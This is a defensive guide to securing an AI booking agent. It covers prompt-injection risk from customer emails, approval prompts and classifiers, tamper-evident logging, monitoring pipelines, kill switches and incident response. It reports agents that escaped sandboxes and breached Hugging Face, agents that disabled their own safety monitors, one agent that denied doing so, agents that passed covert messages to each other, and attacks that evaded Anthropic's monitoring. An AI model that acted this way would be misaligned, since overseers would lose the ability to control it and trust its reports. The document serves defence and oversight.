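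### When a stranger's text steers the agent

A customer's email might contain a hidden instruction to cancel other people's bookings, and the agent could carry it out with its ordinary tools. Bhattarai and Vu, whom Uchibeke cites, trace the danger to a combination of untrusted input, access to private data and the power to act on the outside world. The booking agent needs all three to do its job.

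OpenAI's guide recommends never letting untrusted content authorise a consequential action by itself. One way to do this is to set permissions before the agent reads anything from outside. AC4A, a system tested in *Ajar* (2026), generates permissions only from the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an email that arrives later can't widen them.

Another way is to hide the untrusted text from whatever approves the action. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, called a classifier, to approve or block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the attempt without reading the file, because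 the user's messages never requested it. Separate software scans incoming text and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

This protection depends on who can write in the user's messages. When *Ajar* put its test instructions there, auto mode allowed every call it presented, which is understandable because auto mode treats the user as the source of authority. But if the booking company pasted customers' emails into the user's messages, it would give every customer the authority of its staff. The emails should reach the agent as the result of a tool call.

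Even then, the agent has to take some details from the email, such as the new return date. The policy service can limit the damage by letting the agent change only the sender's own bookings when it handles an email. A hostile customer could then make the agent spoil only her own booking, provided the company has verified who sent the email.

For current attack rates, the best figures come from a test that Trajectory Labs ran in July 2026, commissioned and published by Anthropic in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios and ran each one 10 times against each model:

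| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them less suited to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Even with zero successes in 720 attempts on a model, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent. Repeated runs of the same scenario are probably alike, and if each of the 72 scenarios counts as only one independent test, the upper limit is about 4%.

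The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode adds. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) had the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed no unauthorised write in 288 trials, so the study's protective gate had nothing to stop. That result reflects well on the model, but a safety case can't cite it as evidence that the gate works. To test the gate, engineers have to send it harmful requests themselves.

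### What human approvers see

If a person spent one minute reviewing each of the booking agent's 400 daily writes, approval would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. Reviewing only the 8 production writes would take 8 minutes. It would also be safer, because people pay less attention to approval requests the more often they get them.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people notice a clearly dangerous request. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose,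 so an employee protecting the company's bookings might do better.

Many approval prompts give the user little information about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

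The booking company can make its approver's decision easier by showing the customer's email, the old and new return dates, the number of records changed in the dry run, and anything staff couldn't undo. The policy service should assemble this information from the company's records, since an agent influenced by a stranger might describe its own request misleadingly. The wording also shouldn't encourage approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses prompts that describe the action without recommending approval.

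Telling people about the dangers of agents may not make them more careful about approving actions. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents. Developers who knew of one had about 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, but it evidently isn't enough to prevent it. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

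People look more closely at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The booking company could therefore ask for approval of a whole batch of price changes at once, as long as the policy service then allows only the changes on the approved list.

If the agent obtains a 15-minute credential before it asks for approval, the credential may expire before anyone answers. The company should issue the credential after approval and repeat the policy check then, because the customer may have changed her booking in the meantime.

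### Automated approvers

Software is increasingly taking over routine approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by mid-November. Agents that companies build with Anthropic's development kit still default to manual approval, so the owner of a booking agent, for example, would have to choose auto mode.

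Auto mode allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. The classifier checks most of the others in two stages. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks anything the first flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Anthropic published the error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%.

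In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code as permission to overwrite the code's history. Other guardrail models also make mistakes about consent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested three models on 24 pairs of cases, changing only who had authorised what within each pair. The weakest model judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs, and the best did so in 23.

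In the study with paid testers, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode caught 800 that the testers let through, and the testers caught only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. This suggests that an inattentive human adds very little to a decent classifier, since requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

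Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier's miss rate on these examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

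All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. But it also published the unflattering 17%, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI's guide similarly says that a model's judgement can help with ambiguous cases but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. At the booking company, a classifier could sort the 392 less sensitive writes, while the database's permissions block the deletion of snapshots.

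Neither kind of approver is accurate enough to support the company's top claim alone. For that claim to hold, at most one of the 58 wrong writes the model is assumed to make in ten years can go uncorrected. An approver who caught 13.6% of them would miss about 50, and one that caught 89% would miss about six. Both rates were measured on plainly dangerous commands, and a wrong return date may be harder to catch because it looks like any other date. But an approver with the customer's email on the same screen only has to compare two dates. The company can test its own approver by adding a few wrong dates to the queue, but it should expect some errors to reach the database.

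## Keeping logs the agent cannot alter, and watching them

When a wrong return date gets past both the policy check and the approver, the invented car-rental company needs its logs for two purposes. Someone has to work out what the agent did and on whose authority, and someone has to notice the error while staff can still correct it. The safety case should make a separate claim for each:

- Reconstruction: staff can reconstruct any write afterwards, and attribute it to a copy of the agent, a principal and a credential.
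- Detection: staff notice a harmful write in time to prevent or repair the loss.

Good evidence that a company keeps logs the agent cannot alter does little to show that anyone watches them, and vice versa. A company might keep perfect records that nobody reads until a customer complains, or it might have an alarm that sounds within seconds but doesn't record which copy of the agent set it off.

In logging guidance released in August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly separates near-real-time monitoring from reconstructing a compromise later, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). CISA also warns that a collected log can be useless if its entries arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps.

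### What a record should contain

Investigators usually can't rerun an incident to see what happened. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. The record therefore has to explain the write without any help from the model. For the customer who wanted two more days with her car, the invented company's entry might look like this:

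| Field | Example entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | 1 June, 02:14:07 UTC; entry 18,442 | The order of events, and whether an entry is missing |
| Task | 7731, answering a customer's email | Which other actions belong to the same job |
| Agent | Booking agent, copy 3 | Which copy to stop |
| Model and harness | The exact model version; harness 4.2 | Whether a recent upgrade might explain the behaviour |
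| Principal | The company, under standing instruction 12 | Who authorised this kind of work |
| Credential | Token fingerprint 9f2c; expires 02:29:06 | Which token to revoke, and where else it appears |
| Input sources | Email 55120 (from outside); booking 20417 | Whether a stranger's text could have steered the agent |
| Proposed call | Change the return date of booking 20417 to 5 June | What the model asked for |
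| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 7, version 3 | Which rule to fix if the write was harmful |
| Approver | None required | Whether a person saw the write first |
| Executed call | Change the return date of booking 20417 to 5 June; one row changed | Whether the broker did exactly what the policy service allowed |
| State before and after | 3 June; 5 June | What to put back |
| Link | Hash of entry 18,441 | Whether someone has altered earlier entries |

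The model supplies only the proposed call in each log entry. The policy service, the broker and the database fill in the rest, for the same reason that the policy service doesn't let the model fill in "customer confirmed".

The task number matters because one request can produce many actions. BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. These figures come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي* (2026), which summarizes an article that BeyondTrust sponsored. Without a task number, an investigator would have to guess which commands came from the same request.

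The company should also log the actions that the policy service refuses. A refused attempt to delete a snapshot does no harm, but it may be the only warning before the agent tries to delete it another way. According to Lebanon24, the ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published in October 2026 include keeping such records.

These fields help staff sort incidents by cause. If the email asked for 5 June and the agent entered 15 June, the agent probably made a mistake. An instruction hidden in the email suggests prompt injection. If nothing in the inputs called for the write, the agent probably acted without instruction. If the database shows a write but the broker has no matching entry, someone may have used a stolen credential directly.

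The BeyondTrust article argues that investigators usually don't know an agent's intention during an incident, but they do have its identity, its permissions and a list of its actions. Staff should therefore start by recording what happened, and leave the cause column empty until they have read the agent's inputs.

### The agent's transcript and the database's log

Most agents already keep a transcript. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), it typically holds the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the model's intermediate reasoning and its visible answers. The paper studies open-source assistants like OpenClaw, which run on the user's own machine and can reach files, email and other accounts.

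An agent can be compared to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel, the core program that decides what users may do. On an ordinary server, the kernel writes the audit log, and users can't edit the entries about themselves. Agents often lack that separation. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. If such an agent saves its transcript as an ordinary file, anyone who takes over the agent may be able to rewrite the transcript.

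Even an accurate transcript contains only what passed through the model. In the Opus 5 case, the transcript would have shown a command to compare two database structures, while the database's log could have shown 22 tables disappearing. The database's log can show which credential changed which row, but not the email that prompted the change. Staff need both records, joined by task number and time, to explain a write.

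If the broker's log and the database's log differ about what changed, the database's log is more trustworthy, because the database made the change. The company can find such differences automatically by comparing the two logs each day. If the broker recorded 8 production writes and the database recorded 9 under the agent's credentials, one write bypassed the broker. For this to work, engineers have to confirm that the database logs the old and new values, since many databases don't by default.

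An explanation the agent writes afterwards is even weaker evidence. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls an agent's own account a claim rather than evidence. OpenAI gave a good reason for this caution in October, when it disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring and that one had denied doing so (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

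### Making the log hard to change

Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions of old ones until a set date. It can't detect an entry that was false when it arrived, or one that the broker failed to send. An administrator of the storage account may also be able to shorten the retention period or close the account.

Hash chaining makes changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a one-letter change to the text produces a different code. The log service computes the code of entry n from the entry itself and the code before it:

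hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here H is the hash function, eₙ is the new entry and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. If someone edits entry 18,442, its code no longer matches the one that went into entry 18,443's code.

An intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every later code, which takes a computer seconds, or by cutting off the end of the log. To prevent this, the company needs to send the latest code somewhere the intruder can't reach. If it does so every hour, an intruder can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries, about 17 at the agent's usual pace. The chain still can't be used to tell whether any actions were never logged.

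Separate write authority means that the agent's identity can't write to the log. The policy service, the broker and the database send entries under their own identities. This keeps an agent from forging a record of its good behaviour, but a faulty broker can still send false entries. The separation also fails if one administrator's account controls both the broker and the log, which would be a common-cause failure. The log therefore belongs in a separate account with a different administrator, as does the spare copy of the database.

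The company can also have the broker log each write twice, recording the intended change beforehand and the result afterward. If the broker crashes in between, the missing second entry is a signal to check the database. If the log service doesn't accept the first entry, the broker shouldn't make the change.

To test the claim that staff can reconstruct any production write from the logs, an engineer can take the agent's credentials and try to add, edit and delete decoy log entries. Then someone who didn't build the system picks ten old production writes at random and tries to explain each one from the logs alone. If they can explain only nine, the claim is false.

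### Actions that pass through several agents

When the booking agent asks a second agent to write a confirmation email, each agent logs its own part. The request has to include the task number, and each agent's log should also include the request that prompted its work. Otherwise, staff who found a misleading email in one log would have no way to trace it to a wrong date in the other. The same applies to requests sent as ordinary chat messages, such as the one Anthropic's incident-response agent sent through Slack.

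A company can impose that rule only on its own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sort deployments by who governs the agents in them:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them.
- Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules, and none can control the others' agents alone.
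- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them.

The invented company alone governs its own agents, so it can require a complete chain of records from them. But if a customer's personal assistant is also an AI agent and emails to extend her rental, the company can record only the message and the sender. It can't find out whether the customer asked for the extension or a third party got the assistant to request it. The safety case should therefore claim only that the company can reconstruct events back to the message's arrival. Reid and colleagues also list, among the failures of multi-agent systems, communication that drifts until people can't read it. A complete log would be little help against this failure, but the company can reduce the risk by making its agents exchange requests with fixed fields rather than free text.

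### Secrets, personal data and how long to keep records

A detailed log is also attractive to thieves. Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data may appear in an agent's intermediate messages even when the user never sees them. Storage that prevents deletion makes this worse, since a password that gets into the log stays there. The booking company should log a fingerprint of each token instead of the token, and filter out other secrets before writing each entry. If a secret still gets into the log, staff have to cancel that secret.

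Customers' details need different treatment because the company can't cancel a customer's address. The log can refer to an email by number instead of copying its text. For details the log must hold, the company can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. To erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key. The hash chain stays intact because it covers the encrypted text, but staff can no longer read those details, so the company loses some of its ability to reconstruct old writes.

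How long to keep logs depends mainly on how late a problem may become known. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Suppose the booking agent's supplier announces after 70 days that one version of its model sometimes corrupts dates. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't check which bookings that version changed. It may also have to ask the supplier which version was at fault, because the exact model and version were given for only 12% of the incidents.

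CISA's guidance includes a baseline for US federal agencies of six months of logs that staff can search immediately and a year of logs that they can retrieve. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but that duty is not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Changing car bookings is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, but keeping logs for a year is still a sensible choice for the company. At 400 writes a day, it would keep 146,000 entries, which would take up less than a gigabyte at 5 kilobytes each. Full transcripts would need much more space.

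A retention policy does not prove that the logs exist. Brandy Wityak, who handles incidents for the security company LevelBlue, describes clients who searched for three days before finding that they had never stored the logs they were counting on. Her interview in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026) concerns employees' unapproved use of AI, but a company with an approved agent could easily make the same mistake. The safety case should cite a log entry from eleven months ago that someone has retrieved.

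### What "in time" means

For the detection claim, the company has to compare the time until the loss from a bad write becomes permanent with the time staff need to notice the write, understand it and act.

Staff who compare changed bookings with customers' emails every day can correct most wrong return dates long before the email or the old value disappears from the records. They may have only minutes to catch a false cancellation notice before the customer reads it, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

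Faster detection usually means more false alarms. Suppose the model gets one production write in 500 wrong, as before, and a monitor wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. In 500 writes, or about two months, staff would see about ten false alarms and at most one real error. That's manageable only if staff check the eleventh alert as carefully as the first. The company should therefore measure both how often the monitor raises a real alert and how often staff dismiss one.

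Software can raise an alert, without any judgement about the model, whenever the executed call differs from the permitted one, the agent reaches its limit of 20 production writes, or the log stops receiving entries. A log that stops may mean the agent has disabled the monitor, and the US agencies want operators' shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

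### OpenAI's monitoring results

Some of the most detailed public information about monitoring agents comes from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which the company published on 29 October. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) explains how the checks become more expensive at each step:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to accept many false alarms, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
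2. A second model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation to check what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The last step is the same comparison that the booking company needs to make between its transcript and its database. Most companies that rent a model can't take the first step, because they can't see the model's internal activity. Even OpenAI skips the probes for its most important training runs and for internal use of Codex, and sends activity from both straight to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviews happen at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its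 earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes between reviews.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

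The result is encouraging, but a replay is an easy test. The recorded agents couldn't react to the monitor, but live agents might have hidden their actions or tried to switch it off. OpenAI also knew about the attack when it expanded the system, so the replay shows little about how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. Nor does the replay measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every job would also have passed. As Diario TI points out, OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and no independent validation has appeared.

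A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. The monitors weren't running during the original evaluation, so nobody got an alert from them, but OpenAI did miss other warning signs before the breach.

The escape of 20 September is better evidence because the monitor caught a live agent within 15 minutes. The replay still supports OpenAI's view that it could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. If stopping the agents in July had taken two and a half hours, as it did in September, OpenAI would have stopped them more than 27 hours before the breach.

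A 15-minute response would not have prevented a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. In August, OpenAI's target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, then pause the activity if staff couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A company with such monitoring would still need permissions that prevent a fast deletion, and backups in case those permissions failed.

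For the booking agent, an hour's delay is acceptable in most cases, because the agent averages only one production write every three hours. The database's daily limit would stop a runaway agent long before a reviewer read the alert. The detection claim should therefore cover only harms that develop over hours or days, and give the expected delay for each.

### Whether the US guidance neglects identity logs

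An identity log records which account or token connected to which service, when and from where. Parnes criticises the US agencies for leaving these logs out of their monitoring advice, saying that Practice 3.2 covers the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but not identity. That would be a serious gap, because an agent that uses a valid token on another company's service may look normal in the operator's host and network logs. Parnes is chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

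The criticism is too broad as a judgement on the whole document. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies recommend least privilege and refer to NIST's guidelines on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert, whose company also has a commercial interest, calls identity the strongest part of the document, although the agencies rarely use the word. The two views are compatible, since the agencies could give good advice on limiting credentials and still leave login records off a list of things to watch. Their advice is also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, although The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that deployers can use it too.

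Adding identity logs wouldn't be enough either. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop found that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may all miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. An agent misled by a customer's email still connects with the right token, from the right server, at the usual time.

The booking company needs identity logs mainly to catch credentials in the wrong place. Its authorisation server issues about 8 production tokens a day, so staff can match each one to a task and investigate any that don't match. They can also leave a decoy token, which security engineers call a canary, in a file that the agent can read but never needs. The decoy grants no access, and the service that receives it raises an alert as soon as anyone tries to use it. The US agencies suggest decoys of this general kind. At PocketOS, a decoy might have given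 the first warning, but only if the agent had tried it before the real token.

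## Stopping the agent and restoring what it changed

If someone tries the decoy token at 3 a.m., the on-call lead at the invented car-rental company gets an alert and has to act on it. The safety case needs two claims: that staff can stop every write by the agent within a set time, and that they can repair the damage while they still have a good copy of the data.

Most of the work needed to support both claims happens before any incident. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends listing every role, key and delegation token that a system uses, then making a decision tree for containment. The tree should cover what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

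The booking company's tree is short because stopping the agent disrupts little work. In an eight-hour night the agent makes about 133 writes, two or three of them on the production database, and staff can do the urgent ones by hand in the morning. A faulty agent left running could make 20 bad production writes before it reached its daily limit, so the on-call lead should stop the agent before checking whether the alarm was real.

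### The response, step by step

The company's plan might look like this. Every time limit except the first runs from the moment someone declares an incident.

| Step | Responsible | Time limit | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | On-call lead | 10 minutes after the first alert or complaint | Staff wait for proof |
| Halt the agent and any agents it started | On-call lead | 1 minute | The command reaches only one copy |
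| Revoke credentials and sessions | On-call lead | 5 minutes | An open database connection keeps working |
| Block queued work | On-call lead | 15 minutes | A job scheduled yesterday runs tonight |
| Preserve evidence | Security lead | 1 hour, and before anyone rebuilds a server | Someone deletes the server to be safe |
| Find every affected system | Platform engineer | 4 hours for a first list | The search ends at the first damaged table |
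| Notify | Bookings manager for customers, legal adviser for authorities | The same day, and before an affected customer's next pickup | The company waits until it can explain everything |
| Restore | Infrastructure engineer | 8 hours | An old copy overwrites good new bookings |
| Decide on restart | Managing director | None | Staff want the backlog cleared |

These limits are invented, and a real company would set its own based on how soon each harm becomes permanent. At night the on-call lead carries out the first four steps alone, so the database administrator and the harness engineer should prepare one command that does steps two through four. If that command needs the administrator's password, the lead can't run it while the administrator is asleep.

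### Deciding to stop

When OpenAI's agent got past its network isolation on 20 September, most of the delay in stopping it came after a person had seen the alert. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the agent received its first answer from an outside chatbot at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. Because the automatic stop had failed, staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop the run, and they didn't end it by hand until 12:34.

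If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this run, staff exceeded it by about two hours. A deadline is therefore weak evidence for a safety case until staff have met it in a drill.

Infobae points out that an automatic brake will also stop the system for false alarms, while a manual brake won't stop it until a person responds. False alarms do the booking company little harm, so its most serious alerts should stop the agent automatically.

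Declaring a security incident doesn't by itself stop an agent. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service for software packages that OpenAI's agents had been misusing became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. The agents in the later investigation of the Hugging Face breach were active from 7 to 13 July.

Staff should also be able to declare an incident without an alert. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic reported that 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials, and that it detected only eight of the 40 every time. At a booking company, the first warning may well come from a customer at the desk whose car has gone to someone else.

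### OpenAI's 35 seconds

On 9 November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the new system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room gives each research job an identification number. When a job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system cancels its number, and the engine then refuses the job's further requests. This doesn't depend on researchers' own programs, which is useful because, according to Raj, those programs are scattered across teams and change often. Cancellation can take effect after a delay because the engines briefly store recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

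If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it works again, a design called fail-closed. At launch it applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also keeps checking for models started outside the system.

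OpenAI claims 35 seconds but gives two starting points. In its announcement, it counts from the decision to intervene. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, it counts from when Control Room receives the instruction. The two would differ by five minutes if someone decided to stop a job and then spent that long looking for its number. Neither count includes the time staff need to notice the problem and decide to intervene, which in September was nearly all of the delay.

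Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job. The figure also covers only research. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to customers, so the booking company couldn't cite the figure for its own agent even if the agent ran on an OpenAI model.

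CIOL adds that the research program may keep running after its authorisation ends, although it can't get more output from the model. That would be a serious limitation for an agent with write access. If the agent has just written a script that changes bookings one by one, stopping the model leaves the script running, and the script could make 35 changes in 35 seconds. The booking company therefore needs a second switch that makes the broker refuse all the agent's writes, including those from scripts.

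Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

### What stays active after the process ends

Ending the agent's process stops one program on one machine. Much of what the agent has set in motion is elsewhere:

- Tokens: the database accepts a valid token until it expires, and has no way of knowing that the agent has stopped.
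- Login sessions: a saved session or a reusable token can obtain new tokens, perhaps for days.
- Database commands: a command that the database has already started may run to the end.
- Scheduled jobs: a scheduler on another machine starts a job at the set time, often with a credential of its own.
- Queued messages: a queue keeps each request until some program picks it up.
- Copies: many companies run software that replaces any program that stops, because a stop usually means a crash.
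- Other agents: an agent that accepted a request in a chat channel will carry on with it.

The order of the shutdown steps matters. If staff kill the process first, the software that replaces stopped copies may start a new one within seconds. If they cancel the tokens first, the agent may request new ones. The prepared command should therefore set the permitted number of copies to zero, block the agent's identity at the service that issues credentials, cancel existing tokens and then close open database connections. It should also pause the queue and the scheduler without deleting their contents, which may help staff work out what the agent was trying to do.

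When staff suspend the agent's scheduled jobs, they should also suspend the backup system's automatic deletion of old snapshots. Most backup systems do this by default, and during an incident an old snapshot may be the only clean one.

Agents can also leave instructions for each other. In July, OpenAI's agents left each other messages by writing files to the package service, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. If the booking agent has a shared memory or folder, staff should copy its contents and then empty it before any other agent reads it.

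### Evidence, affected systems and notice

The company should cut a suspect server off from the network and copy its disk and, if possible, its memory, rather than delete the server at once, as staff are often tempted to do. Single-use servers, which are deleted when a task ends, are good for security, but the evidence on them is lost unless someone has arranged to copy it.

*CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) describes how the US cybersecurity agency handled a leak of its own credentials. In May 2026, CISA learned that administrators' credentials, including keys to its cloud platform, were in a public code repository under a contractor's personal account. It hid the repository but kept a copy for investigators, took the development environment offline and revoked the responsible person's access. It also replaced all its administrators'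 credentials in every environment. The booking company could reasonably replace every credential the agent could read, because staff may not know for days which ones the agent used.

To find the affected systems, the platform engineer searches the logs for the agent's token fingerprints and task numbers, then traces each write to everything it affected. A changed return date may have reached the payment system, the depot's list of cars and a confirmation email. The engineer should also check other agents that run the same model or share the same tools, as they may have the same fault.

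Companies have been slow to tell those affected. Parnes reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days. A customer due to collect a car on Saturday can't wait for a full explanation. The bookings manager can tell her on Friday that her booking may be wrong and ask her to confirm it.

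NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuing exchange of lessons between organisations. The legal adviser should look up the company's reporting duties and deadlines in advance, because they vary by country and kind of data.

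The plan also needs an emergency contact at each supplier, since most of PocketOS's outage passed before its founder and Railway's team made contact. The National Law Review advises companies to check what notice and cooperation their supplier contracts require.

Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee may propose making an incident public, and the company's safety advisory group decides if people disagree. A smaller company could copy this process. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also looks for such incidents itself.

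### The US agencies' ten practices

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published the first government guidance written specifically for incidents that an AI agent causes. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. | Limit agents to the access they need, expect them to find weak settings, build ways to stop them quickly, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems |
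| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Define what each agent may do, watch the model, harness, host and network, and keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Keep refused tool calls as well as completed ones, stop affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke credentials and remove hidden ways back in |
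| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. | Rebuild from verified copies, test every control, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet legal duties, and publish details where appropriate |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". The Vanguard USA reports that CISA says the practices are aimed particularly at agents with reduced safeguards that are not yet in public use. A booking agent is very different from these agents, but most of the advice on preparation and shutdown suits it well.

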